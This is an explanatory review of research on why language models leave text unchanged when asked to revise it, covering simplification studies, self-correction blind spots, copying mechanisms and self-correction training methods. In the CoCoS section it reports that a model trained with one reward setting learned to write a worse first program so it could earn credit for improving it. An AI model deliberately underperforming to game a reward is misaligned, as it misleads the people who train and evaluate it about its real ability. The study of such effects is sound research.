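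In the 2017 Wikipedia experiment, the unedited original scored higher than both trained systems. *Simplifying Sentences with Sequence to Sequence Models* (2018) also found that original sentences scored well on BLEU and ROUGE, another overlap measure, even though they were longer and more complex than the generated ones.

An unchanged copy is sometimes the best output available. *Evaluating Transfer Learning for Simplifying GitHub READMEs* (2023) examined 100 sentences from software documentation and found that its higher-scoring models tended to copy more. One of these models returned a sentence about a programming function unchanged, while a weaker model shortened the same sentence into nonsense, describing a function that "returns a value if a mathematical is not a function".

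SARI, the score Diab used for sentence revision, is meant to remove the advantage of copying. It averages separate scores for the words kept, deleted and added, so a copy normally scores only on the words it keeps. Copying still scored high in Diab's test, so SARI doesn't remove the advantage completely.

Human ratings can also exclude copies. In *Large-scale Hierarchical Alignment for Data-driven Text Rewriting* (2018), eight people rated the outputs for grammar, meaning and simplicity, but only after the researchers had removed every output identical to its input.

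### Simplification with general-purpose models

Exact copies largely disappear in the one recent test covered here that counted them. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification*, asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, to simplify medical abstracts. For each sentence, the model chose a strategy, such as rephrasing or splitting, and then carried it out. The share of exact copies was 0.00 on both test sets, which contained 37 and 217 texts.

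The evaluation joined the sentences of each abstract before scoring, so finding no unchanged abstracts doesn't rule out individual copied sentences. But the model edited heavily. Its outputs on the smaller set were less than half as long as the originals, and it deleted 70% of the material, compared with 60% in the human versions.

Whether the model's revisions look better than the unchanged text also depends on the score used. On the 37 abstracts, the untouched originals scored higher than the model's simplifications on BLEU (20.5 vs. 10.4) but much lower on SARI (12.0 vs. 42.3).

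Smaller models still returned their input. *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025) reports that LLaMA 3.2, when asked to simplify Spanish text, kept returning the original sentence, among other recurring mistakes. The team switched to Gemma 3, which followed the formatting instructions better. The paper doesn't give a rate for unchanged output.

*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) reports a striking figure that is probably wrong. GPT-4o-mini simplified research summaries, and 47 of its outputs had an average BLEU score of 0.949 against their originals. That score would mean almost no editing, since changing two words in the newsletter paragraph already lowers BLEU to 0.81.

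The examples that Im and Färber print don't show the model copying its input. In the most lightly edited one, the model expanded two abbreviations, replaced a few phrases and dropped a repeated sentence, but left the opening and closing sentences alone. In another, it reworded every sentence, and the human expert's version stayed closer to the original. Yet the experts' average score was only 0.349. Because the examples conflict with the averages, the average of 0.949 is weak evidence of copying.

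### Copies that the model did not make

The software that calls a model can also return the original text. Hofmann, Dauenhauer and colleagues (2025), in *THM@SimpleText 2025*, asked small Gemini and OpenAI models to simplify 9,160 short scientific texts, usually ten at a time. If a batch came back with the wrong number of texts, they resent its texts one by one. If that also failed, they submitted the original as the simplified version.

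In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to return a usable answer for 1,550 texts, or 17%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the number ranged from 22 to 1,268 depending on the prompt. The submitted files contained the original text in all these cases, so anyone comparing them with the originals would have counted these as texts that the model returned unchanged.

In the same experiment, an unchanged output was correct for many texts. A separate program first put square brackets around difficult terms, and the simplification prompts asked the model to replace or explain them. One prompt also forbade changes outside the brackets. Because 3,473 of the texts (38%) had no brackets, a model that followed that prompt exactly would have returned them unchanged.

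### Approving its own mathematics

A model asked to review its own answer may find no fault with it and leave it unchanged. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested a loop in which a model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it using the comments, for up to four rounds. On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) commented "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

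ChatGPT's first answers were right 74.8% of the time. Even if every comment that found a fault was about a wrong answer, ChatGPT approved wrong answers to at least 19% of the problems, which is about three quarters of all its wrong answers. After the full loop of feedback and revision, 75.0% of its answers were right.

Madaan and colleagues explain that a mathematical error may sit in a single line, and that a chain of reasoning that looks consistent can hide it. The gains were larger, more than five percentage points, when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. ChatGPT also revised effectively when the faults were easier to see. For example, its score for making code readable rose from 27.7 to 63.1.

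The 94% is a rate of favourable comments, which is not quite the same as a rate of unchanged texts. It also comes from a model several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would approve its own mistakes.

### Comparing the rates

The measured rates differ in more than the model:

| Task and model | What was counted | Unchanged | Share needing a change |
|---|---|---|---|
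| Library upgrade, Opus 4.6, no notes | Projects | 22% | All |
| Library upgrade, Opus 4.6, raw notes | Projects | 34% | All |
| Library upgrade, GPT-5.5, DepRepair's rules | Projects | 11% | All |
| Program repair, 300 cases | Cases | 7% | All |
| Simplification, NTS, WikiLarge | Sentences | 43% | About 84%, judging by the human version |
| Simplification, Llama 3.3 70B | Abstracts | 0% | All, judging by the human versions |

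An average of these figures would not describe any actual task. The length of the text alone can change the rate enormously. Suppose a model returns 43% of sentences unchanged, and each sentence is independent of the others. It would return a ten-sentence abstract entirely unchanged only about once in 4,600 attempts, so a study that counted only whole abstracts would rarely detect the behavior.

Yang's direct prompts asked for a diff, while the simplification systems wrote out whole sentences. How often a model returns its input unchanged in one format may not predict how often it does so in the other.

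The rate at which models return text unchanged in simplification doesn't carry over to other kinds of editing. In grammar correction, the ideal rate depends on how many sentences were already correct. If 40 of 100 were, a perfect corrector returns those 40 unchanged. A bad one could also return 40 unchanged, by copying 20 incorrect sentences and altering 20 correct ones. In paraphrase, a copy always fails, because the user asked for different words. In style transfer, such as making an informal message formal, a copy is sometimes right, because some messages already have the requested style.

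There is little evidence about the newest models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 both have successors, for which there are no comparable counts of empty patches. The figures for prose come from even older models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, which both date from 2024. Neither was tested on the everyday request to "improve this paragraph".

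## Why does a model copy text it was told to change?

Four explanations fit the evidence, and more than one can apply to the same request. A model may copy the text because copying is an easy way to continue its output, because it misses the fault, because the instructions rule out the repair, or because the text is already close to what it would write itself. Most of the relevant experiments did not ask a model to revise a flawed text, so using their results to explain why a model returns its input unchanged usually requires a further inference.

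### Copying is the easy continuation

Language models contain components called attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as an attention head that makes token B more probable after token A if B followed A earlier in the text.

Suppose a model is rewriting the newsletter paragraph and has just written "most of them". An induction head attends to the draft and promotes "was", the word that followed "them" there. The model's learned grammar promotes "were", and the output depends on which influence is stronger. Copying probably has a larger advantage at "four months", because "three" becomes likely only if the model has counted the months from March to May.

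Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words, then switched off the 32 strongest token-copying heads. When prompted to copy a literary sentence, Llama 2 now paraphrased it, changing the word order and dropping the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama 3 turned a short Python loop into a list comprehension, a more compact way to write the same operation.

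Word-for-word copying therefore depends partly on specific heads, and a model can restate a text without them. But these models had no instruction tuning, and the prompts encouraged copying, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads cause models to return text unchanged when asked to revise it. The paraphrases were also no better than the originals, so weakening the heads during a revision might change the text without fixing its problems.

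Components other than induction heads also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports tests on eight small open models. In one, Pythia-70M, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, but removing that layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, lowered it by 2.16.

The probability that a model returns a text unchanged is the product of its probabilities of copying each token, given that it has copied all the earlier ones. Suppose each word in the newsletter paragraph is one token, and the model copies each of the 27 correct words with probability 0.999. The table shows the results for three invented probabilities of copying each of the two errors, assuming the correction gets the remaining probability. "Sampling" means temperature 1, where the model picks each token according to its probability.

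| Probability of copying each error | Unchanged, sampling | Both errors fixed, sampling | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 48% | 9% | Always unchanged |
| 0.4 | 16% | 35% | Both always fixed |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79% | Both always fixed |

At temperature 0, a model will return the whole paragraph unchanged every time if its probability of copying is just above one half at each error, even though the correct words are almost as likely.

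Repetition makes copying even more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a model the same sentence many times in a row and measured the probability of each token. With one earlier copy in the context, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable than the first time, even when the sentence was a string of random words. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

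A request for revision puts at least one copy of the draft in the context. If the conversation also contains several nearly identical versions, the model should be more likely to repeat their shared wording. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues used a small model that had only learned to continue Wikipedia articles and was given no instructions.

The ease of copying from the context can't explain why a model returns one draft unchanged and rewrites another, because both drafts were in the context. It also can't explain the empty patches in Yang and colleagues' tests on broken programs, because an empty patch contains no copied code.

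### The model misses the fault

If a model detects no error in a text, it has no basis for changing it. The most detailed evidence concerns mistakes in a model's own replies. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tries to distinguish cases where the model lacks the knowledge to correct such a mistake from cases where it has the knowledge but does not use it.

In each test, Tsui presented the same question and wrong answer in two ways. In the first, the wrong answer was in the user's message. In the second, Tsui inserted it into the model's own reply and let the model continue from there. When the user wrote that the answer to 1 + 1 is 3, the model replied that this was incorrect and explained why the answer is 2. When the same statement was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting it.

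The tests used three sets of questions:

- 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A.
- 1,313 school mathematics problems, with errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the solutions.
- 448 harder mathematics problems, with real mistakes from earlier model outputs.

Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

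On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply. The blind spot is the relative drop between the two, 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. It averaged 64.5% over all three sets for 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning. The models could correct many of these errors in a user's message but failed to correct the same errors in their own replies.

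Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, nearly matching DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, rose from 12% to 87%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without these added words, and Tsui attributes the difference to their training data, which contains far more examples of self-correction.

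Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The average difference in internal activity between the two conditions gave a direction that represents whose turn the text is in. Shifting the activity along that direction, toward the user's turn, led to more corrections. A random shift of the same size generally had little effect.

"Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it must work in some other way. Tsui suggests that the models learned from ordinary text that people tend to reconsider after using such words.

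This blind spot does not explain why a model would copy the errors in a newsletter paragraph that a user has pasted in, because the models corrected errors more often when they appeared in the user's message. It is a better explanation when a user asks a model to improve the model's own draft, but that case still differs from Tsui's tests, where the models were continuing an answer and nobody had asked them to check it.

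The headline figure also comes from inserted errors. Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved each one into a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So moving a draft out of the model's own turn would probably help the model catch only a small share of its natural mistakes. For the others, the results can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

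Evidence from real conversations also suggests that models rely too much on their earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who received code for UMAP, a data-analysis method, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The new code kept a distance setting that belonged to UMAP. Without the earlier reply in its context, the model wrote correct code.

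A judge model found problems of this broad kind in 14% of 729 GPT-5.2 replies. In the most common type, with 39 cases, GPT-5.2 followed the content or task of an earlier answer and neglected the new instruction. Huang and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the flagged replies. All 96 problems in the three most common categories disappeared.

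The length of the conversation was therefore not the main cause. But this result was almost guaranteed, because an error can hardly carry over from a reply that has been replaced. Replacing the replies also removed both the text to copy and the model's own turn, so either could be the cause.

Models do not always correct a mistake when it is pointed out. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, a second model with access to the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options, although trying each option in turn would have reached the right one.

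Jiang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still hadn't solved. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Accuracy improved when the researchers drew 25 new answers and discarded any that the model had already tried, but this did not close the gap. Whether errors persisted was not related to the model's confidence, the popularity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and the researchers found no mechanism for the persistence. The study used older models and tracked only final answers, so it doesn't show how often the full text came back unchanged, but it does show that failing to notice the fault can't be the only cause.

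### The instructions rule out the repair

A prompt can ask for an improvement and also forbid the edits that would produce one. If the prompt is "Improve this paragraph, but preserve all claims," the model may correct "was" in the newsletter paragraph, but it may not change "four months" to "three months" because that alters a claim. If the prompt says "Preserve all claims and wording," the model may make neither correction. It can then obey the restriction only by returning the paragraph unchanged, which doesn't fulfill the request to improve it.

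Careful prompts often include such restrictions because users worry about unwanted changes. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to make abstracts clearer, more coherent and more concise, and added eight requirements, seven of which limit what the model may change. For example, it must not add information, remove anything important or alter the meaning of any statement, and it should revise only where the result is a genuine improvement. These requirements allow a light edit, but if an abstract is already clear, they make returning it unchanged the correct response.

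*ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) also told models to preserve the meaning, but asked for different wording and sentence structure where possible. Four small open models rewrote 1,800 human texts with this prompt, and the average edit distance was 0.602, about ten times the distance for GPT-5.5's first revisions. The models and texts also differed, so the prompt can't be credited with the whole difference. A fair test would give one model the same texts with and without each restriction and count the unchanged outputs. Without such a test, conflicting instructions are a plausible but undemonstrated cause of unchanged revisions.

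### The text already suits the model

A request such as "polish this" does not specify a fault, so the model has to judge what would be better. If the draft is already close to what the model would most likely write, it may have little to change.

Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) found in *Raidar* that models edit machine-written text less than human-written text when asked to "polish", "refine" or "rewrite" it. In one example, GPT-3.5 replaced almost every phrase of a customer's review of a nail salon. When it rewrote a similar machine-written review, it only joined the last two sentences, using "with a".

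Mao and colleagues used this difference in editing to build a detector of machine-written text, which scored 95 out of 100 on code but only 60 on news. They hypothesize that the difference arises because machine-written text has a high probability under the model, which therefore treats it as high in quality. The editing distances alone don't test this hypothesis.

Self-preference is researchers' term for a model's tendency to favour its own text. The model may recognise its own work, as the term can suggest, but a preference for familiar wording would have the same effect. Mao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite text by several other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and could still often distinguish that text from human writing. This result fits a general preference for machine-like wording better than it fits a model recognising its own work.

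*Learn-to-Distance* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument. It treats the texts a model can produce as a limited region within the space of all texts. Rewriting a human text moves it into that region, while rewriting a machine-written text moves it between points within the region. If a human text and its counterpart inside the region would receive the same range of rewrites, as the proof assumes, then the average distance between a text and its rewrite is larger for human writing than for machine writing. But the distance for machine writing need not be zero, so the proof does not predict that a model will return its own text unchanged.

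Perrone and Romano provide the most direct comparison. They had each model rewrite both human texts and texts it had generated itself on the same topics, with closely parallel instructions. The models changed their own texts less, with an average edit distance of 0.348, compared with 0.602 for the human texts.

Part of this gap may come from length. The human texts shrank from an average of 297 words to 227, or 24%, while the models' own texts shrank by only 11%. The models could write at most 512 tokens, which probably cut off some rewrites of the longest human texts. Perrone and Romano do not claim to have isolated the effect of authorship. A distance of 0.348 is also far above any threshold for a near-copy, so a model will still rewrite its own prose substantially when the prompt asks for new wording.

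Wu and colleagues' abstracts are weaker evidence. GPT-5.5's first revision changed 7.6% of the characters in abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and 5.9% in abstracts from 2025. Many of the later authors may have used a model to polish their drafts, which would have left less to change. But there were only 15 abstracts from 2020, and scientific style may have changed for other reasons.

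This explanation overlaps with the one that copying is easy. Xu and colleagues found that repeating a sentence raised its probability fastest when the sentence was already probable, so a draft in the model's own style may both be easier to copy and need less change by the model's standards.

### Telling the causes apart

An unchanged output looks the same whatever caused it, so finding the cause requires changing one part of the request and trying again. Raising the temperature made unchanged outputs rarer in Li and colleagues' experiment with app layouts, but it is a poor test because added randomness makes an exact copy less likely whatever the cause.

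These tests are more specific, though each needs several runs, because a single changed output may be chance:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy copying | Ask for a list of edits instead of the full text | The list contains the missing corrections |
| Missed fault | Ask in a new conversation whether the text has errors | The model does not name the fault |
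| Error in the model's own turn | Paste the same draft into a new conversation as the user's text | The model now corrects it |
| Conflicting instructions | Remove the restrictions one at a time | The correction appears when one particular restriction goes |
| Text already suits the model | Insert an obvious error | The model fixes that error and leaves everything else alone |

Asking for a list of edits is an imperfect test of whether models copy because copying is easy, since it also prompts the model to look for faults. A cleaner experiment would keep the prompt the same and weaken copying inside the model. This is hard in ordinary models, which spread copying over many components.

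*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying. On sequences of 128 tokens, the rest of such a model contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. An experimenter could turn down the copying component during a revision and see whether the model corrects errors or only paraphrases.

A model may also copy different faults in the same text for different reasons. If it is asked about the newsletter paragraph in a new conversation, it might identify the verb error but not the contradiction about the months. In that case, it could detect that "was" was wrong but copied it anyway, whereas it probably copied "four" because it had not detected the contradiction.

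## How does training teach a model to leave its answers alone?

Models can learn to copy their own answers during training, even from examples of successful corrections. The clearest demonstration is from 2024, when Kumar and colleagues tried to teach Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own mathematics. Some of their methods slightly improved the model's first answers but almost stopped it from changing them. They call this *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then make trivial edits or none.

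### Learning from examples of correction

In each trial, the model solved a problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and then tried again after receiving the "if any" correction prompt, which did not reveal whether its first answer was right. Before any special training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

Kumar and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to assign higher probability to example outputs. They built the examples from the model's own answers, which they marked right or wrong using an answer key. One method, STaR, kept only the trials in which the model had gone from a wrong answer to a right one. The other, Pair-SFT, paired a wrong answer with a right one, as if the model had made the correction itself.

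Neither set of examples showed the model keeping a correct answer, so Kumar and colleagues also made a version of each set with added pairs in which both the first and second answers were correct.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, right-to-right added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
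| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, right-to-right added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

With STaR, the added pairs prevented most of the damage but also halved the number of repairs. With Pair-SFT, they eliminated both.

The model could have produced the zeros in the last row by copying its answers or by replacing wrong answers with different wrong ones, so Kumar and colleagues also measured the edit distance between the two attempts. The fine-tuned models edited less than the original model and often made no changes.

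A likely reason is that fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the second answer, whether or not it has found an error in the first. In a right-to-right pair, the first answer helps predict the second. It helps much less in a wrong-to-right pair, but the model can use that difference only if it can detect that the first answer is wrong. If it can't, it may learn to keep every answer.

Pair-SFT had another weakness, which Kumar and colleagues call distribution shift. Its examples contained mistakes made by the original model, but the fine-tuned model made different ones. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The same happened with code. After this fine-tuning, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3%, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its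 own programs.

### Rewarding progress

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This addresses distribution shift, because the mistakes always come from the current model. But it did not prevent collapse when Kumar and colleagues rewarded Gemini for a correct second answer. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases.

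A model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to find and fix its mistakes, or by learning to solve the problems the first time and repeat its answers. The second strategy is easier to learn, but it leaves every mistake in place on new problems.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, tries to make repetition less rewarding in two stages:

1. Training rewards only the second answer and penalises any change in how the model writes its first. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Because the first answers can't improve much, copying them can't raise the reward much either.
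2. Training rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, *α*(*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>). Here *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* sets the size of the bonus.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, set *α* to 10 when they rebuilt SCoRe for newer models. With that value, the rewards for the two attempts add up as follows, leaving out the penalties:

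| First answer | Second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 60.0% of the mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The original model lost 11.2 points between attempts and the trained one gained 4.4, which Kumar and colleagues report as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Most of that improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones (1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%). The other 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers.

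In mathematics, SCoRe mainly taught the model to stop changing right answers to wrong ones. After training, the model corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from just under 10%. This rate rose somewhat more than the number of corrections did, because the trained model had fewer wrong first answers to correct.

On a set of programming tasks, the gain came mostly from repairs. After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 15.2% of its programs, up from 7.9%, and its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

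Both stages contributed to the result in mathematics. Removing the first stage cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. A model trained only to give one good answer scored 61.8% on its first attempt, the highest of all, but dropped to 59.4% on its second.

### A model that already copies

SCoRe assumes that the model's second answer already differs somewhat from its first. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that this assumption fails for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Before self-correction training, asking the model to correct its Python programs fixed 1.4% of them and broke 0.6%. When its second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first (a normalised edit distance of at most 0.05) in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

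When Cho and colleagues applied SCoRe's first stage to this model, the penalty on the first answer grew rapidly and the reward fell to zero. They argue that the penalty also held back the second answer. The same model writes both answers, and here they were nearly identical programs. So an update that made a different second answer more likely also tended to change the first, which increased the penalty.

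To test this, they fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on examples that paired a first program by Qwen with a second by Gemini. This copy wrote two different programs, and SCoRe's first stage no longer collapsed, even with a strong penalty. Training the ordinary Qwen model without the penalty also prevented the collapse. Both results support the explanation, but the fine-tuned copy had also been deliberately overfitted to the programming problems, so it differed from the ordinary model in more than how much it copied.

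Cho and colleagues' own method, CoCoS, drops the special penalty on the first answer and includes that answer in the reward instead. For two attempts, the accumulated reward is:

*R* = *γr*<sub>1</sub> + (*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of tests that each program passes, so a partial repair earns something. The number *γ* sets how much a good first answer is worth:

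| First program | Second program | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | Passes all tests | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fails all tests | Passes all tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes all tests | Fails all tests | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fails all tests | Fails all tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *γ* = 0, the model gets no reward for writing two good programs, and it often learned to write a worse first program so that it could improve on it. At *γ* = 1, only the second program counts, so copying a good first program is rewarded as much as repairing a bad one, and the model did not learn to correct itself. Cho and colleagues chose 0.5, which weakens the incentive to write a bad first program but does not remove it, because a failure followed by a repair still gets more reward than two successes.

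In practice, the first programs were still good. Qwen trained with CoCoS solved 45.0% of the test problems on the first attempt and 54.2% on the second. Its revisions fixed incorrect programs for 11.0% of the problems and broke correct ones for 1.8%. The gain between attempts was 12.2 points for a small DeepSeek model but only 2.2 for a small Llama model. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about large models.

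### Checking before revising

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) observed the same collapse in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. With plain two-attempt reinforcement learning, the share of answers that changed fell sharply during training. Their version of SCoRe slowed the fall but ended with almost the same accuracy on the second attempt, 63.9% compared with 64.0%.

In PAG, the model first judges its own answer and writes a second one only if it judges the first to be wrong. Accuracy rose from 62.2% on the first attempt to 65.2% on the second. When Jiang, Xiong and colleagues made the model revise every answer, whatever its verdict, the collapse into copying returned. This fits the idea that models learn to copy because many first answers are right. Once the model is trained, its verdicts of "wrong" are usually accurate, so copying an answer it has judged wrong will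 usually fail.

Training improved the model's ability to recognise its wrong answers far more than its ability to fix them. The trained model recognised 65.8% of its wrong answers, up from 4.4%, but gained only three points from revising. It could have repaired only about a third of the errors it recognised, even allowing for the right answers that it wrongly rejected and may have made wrong.

### Reasoning models

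Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. Many learn to do so through reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, usually with a single attempt at each problem. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that single-attempt training can make a model more repetitive over several attempts. They trained a small model this way and told it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where all five attempts failed, it gave the same answer every time.

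They also compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. The share of answers that the model had not already tried fell from 38.0% to 15.4% in one small model and from 78.0% to 65.7% in a larger one.

Liu and colleagues attribute unchanged answers to training that concentrates probability on fewer answers. The chance that two independent attempts give the same answer is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible answers. With five equally likely answers, that chance is 5 × 0.2², or 20%. If training raises one answer to 80% and leaves 5% for each of the others, the chance rises to 65%. This calculation ignores the possibility that a model could use its earlier attempts to rule answers out.

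One remedy was to train the model over several attempts at each problem, with "try again" as the only feedback and a penalty for repeating an answer. For a small Qwen model, the share of mathematics problems solved within five attempts rose from 79.7% to 88.5%. The feedback always followed a wrong answer, so the model never had to decide whether to keep a correct one.

Reasoning models also tend to confirm answers they have already reached within a single chain of reasoning. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight such models on mathematics problems and located every point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the later rechecks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Many of the unchanged answers were already correct, so the 90% is not a failure rate.

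In two models compared before and after reinforcement learning, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 percentage points, but the gain from rechecking grew by only 0.1 and 0.3. The training had not made the models noticeably better at correcting mistakes. This is milder than collapse, since rechecking still added between 1.4 and 3.5 points across the eight models.

Training on more examples of correction did not help. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of worked solutions. The share of solutions that included a successful correction ranged from none to all, depending on the set. After a wrong answer, the model gave a right one 5.0% of the time when trained on solutions without corrections and 5.3% of the time when every solution had one.

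Tsui credits reasoning models' self-correction to their training data, where 99% of examples contained a word such as "Wait". This is compatible with Kang's finding, because all of Kang's examples included rechecking, even those without a successful correction. Models may need training examples of rechecking to attempt it, but may gain little from examples where it succeeds.

Models also need enough ability in the subject to learn to correct themselves. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested models on mathematics in Korean and found that reinforcement learning did not bring out self-correction in models that reasoned poorly in that language.

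The most recent evidence suggests that whether a model keeps its answer depends on how it is prompted to reconsider. When Abbasloo and Cheng asked a model to review and update its answer, it kept the answer in 95% of 2,616 trials. In another test, Gemini 3.8 Flash argued against the answers of Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from 2025. When Qwen was right and the challenge was wrong, Qwen kept its answer only 30.6% of the time. SCoRe training improved Qwen's first answers but lowered that figure to 26.9%.

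Abbasloo and Cheng's method has the model argue against its answer, judge whether the answer in that argument is correct, and then answer again. The reward depends on this judgment and both answers. After this training, Qwen kept 78.0% of its right answers under the same challenge, but the share of correct challenges it accepted fell from 97.0% to 73.4%.

### From answers to prose

None of these experiments trained a model to edit prose. Their rewards would be hard to transfer because SCoRe and CoCoS need a reliable automatic score for the text before and after revision, and such scores are seldom available for prose.

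The supervised fine-tuning explanation for copying is easier to apply to other models, because it requires only training examples in which the output repeats the input. Some older text simplification datasets had many such examples, and models trained on them often copied their input. To show that these examples cause copying, an experimenter would have to vary their share in an editing dataset, keep everything else the same, and count how often the trained models copy.

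The effect of training also depends on whose text the model is revising. Pair-SFT made Gemini 1.0 Pro better at repairing another model's programs but worse at revising its own. A model that has learned to leave its own answers alone might therefore still edit a user's newsletter normally.

Open-ended writing can also fail without any copying. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, and could not copy a published item. The models then explained why their rejected questions had failed and wrote replacements.

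The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed replacements had the same kind of fault as before. Reasoning models improved no more than the others. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, measured repetition directly and reports that 56.1% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong after self-correction were the same answer again. Counting repeated answers would detect many of those failures, but it could miss faults like those in the trick questions.

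## What happens when a model revises the same text again and again?

The edits usually shrink within a few rounds, whether or not the model has fixed the text's faults. A text has converged when it stops changing, and the convergence is premature if the text still contains faults that the revision should have removed.

Suppose a model repeatedly revises its own output, and each prompt contains only a fixed instruction and the latest version. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, a version that comes back unchanged once will come back unchanged in every later round, because the prompt stays the same. If there is also a length limit, the model can write only finitely many texts, so it must eventually return to an earlier one. From then on, it repeats either a single text or a cycle of two or more.

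This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the revisions. For example, a model that copied every input would reach a fixed point in the first round. Random sampling removes both guarantees, because the model can then give different replies to the same text.

### How quickly the edits shrink

Wu and colleagues made the most detailed measurements on a recent model. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from papers at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, over ten rounds. They turned off the model's reasoning, so it wrote each revision without first working through the text. Every round used the same prompt, with the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract.

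| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that came back exactly unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% |
| Average rounds before that happened | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Average rounds before changes stayed below 2% | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Average change in the last round | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 56% | 92% |

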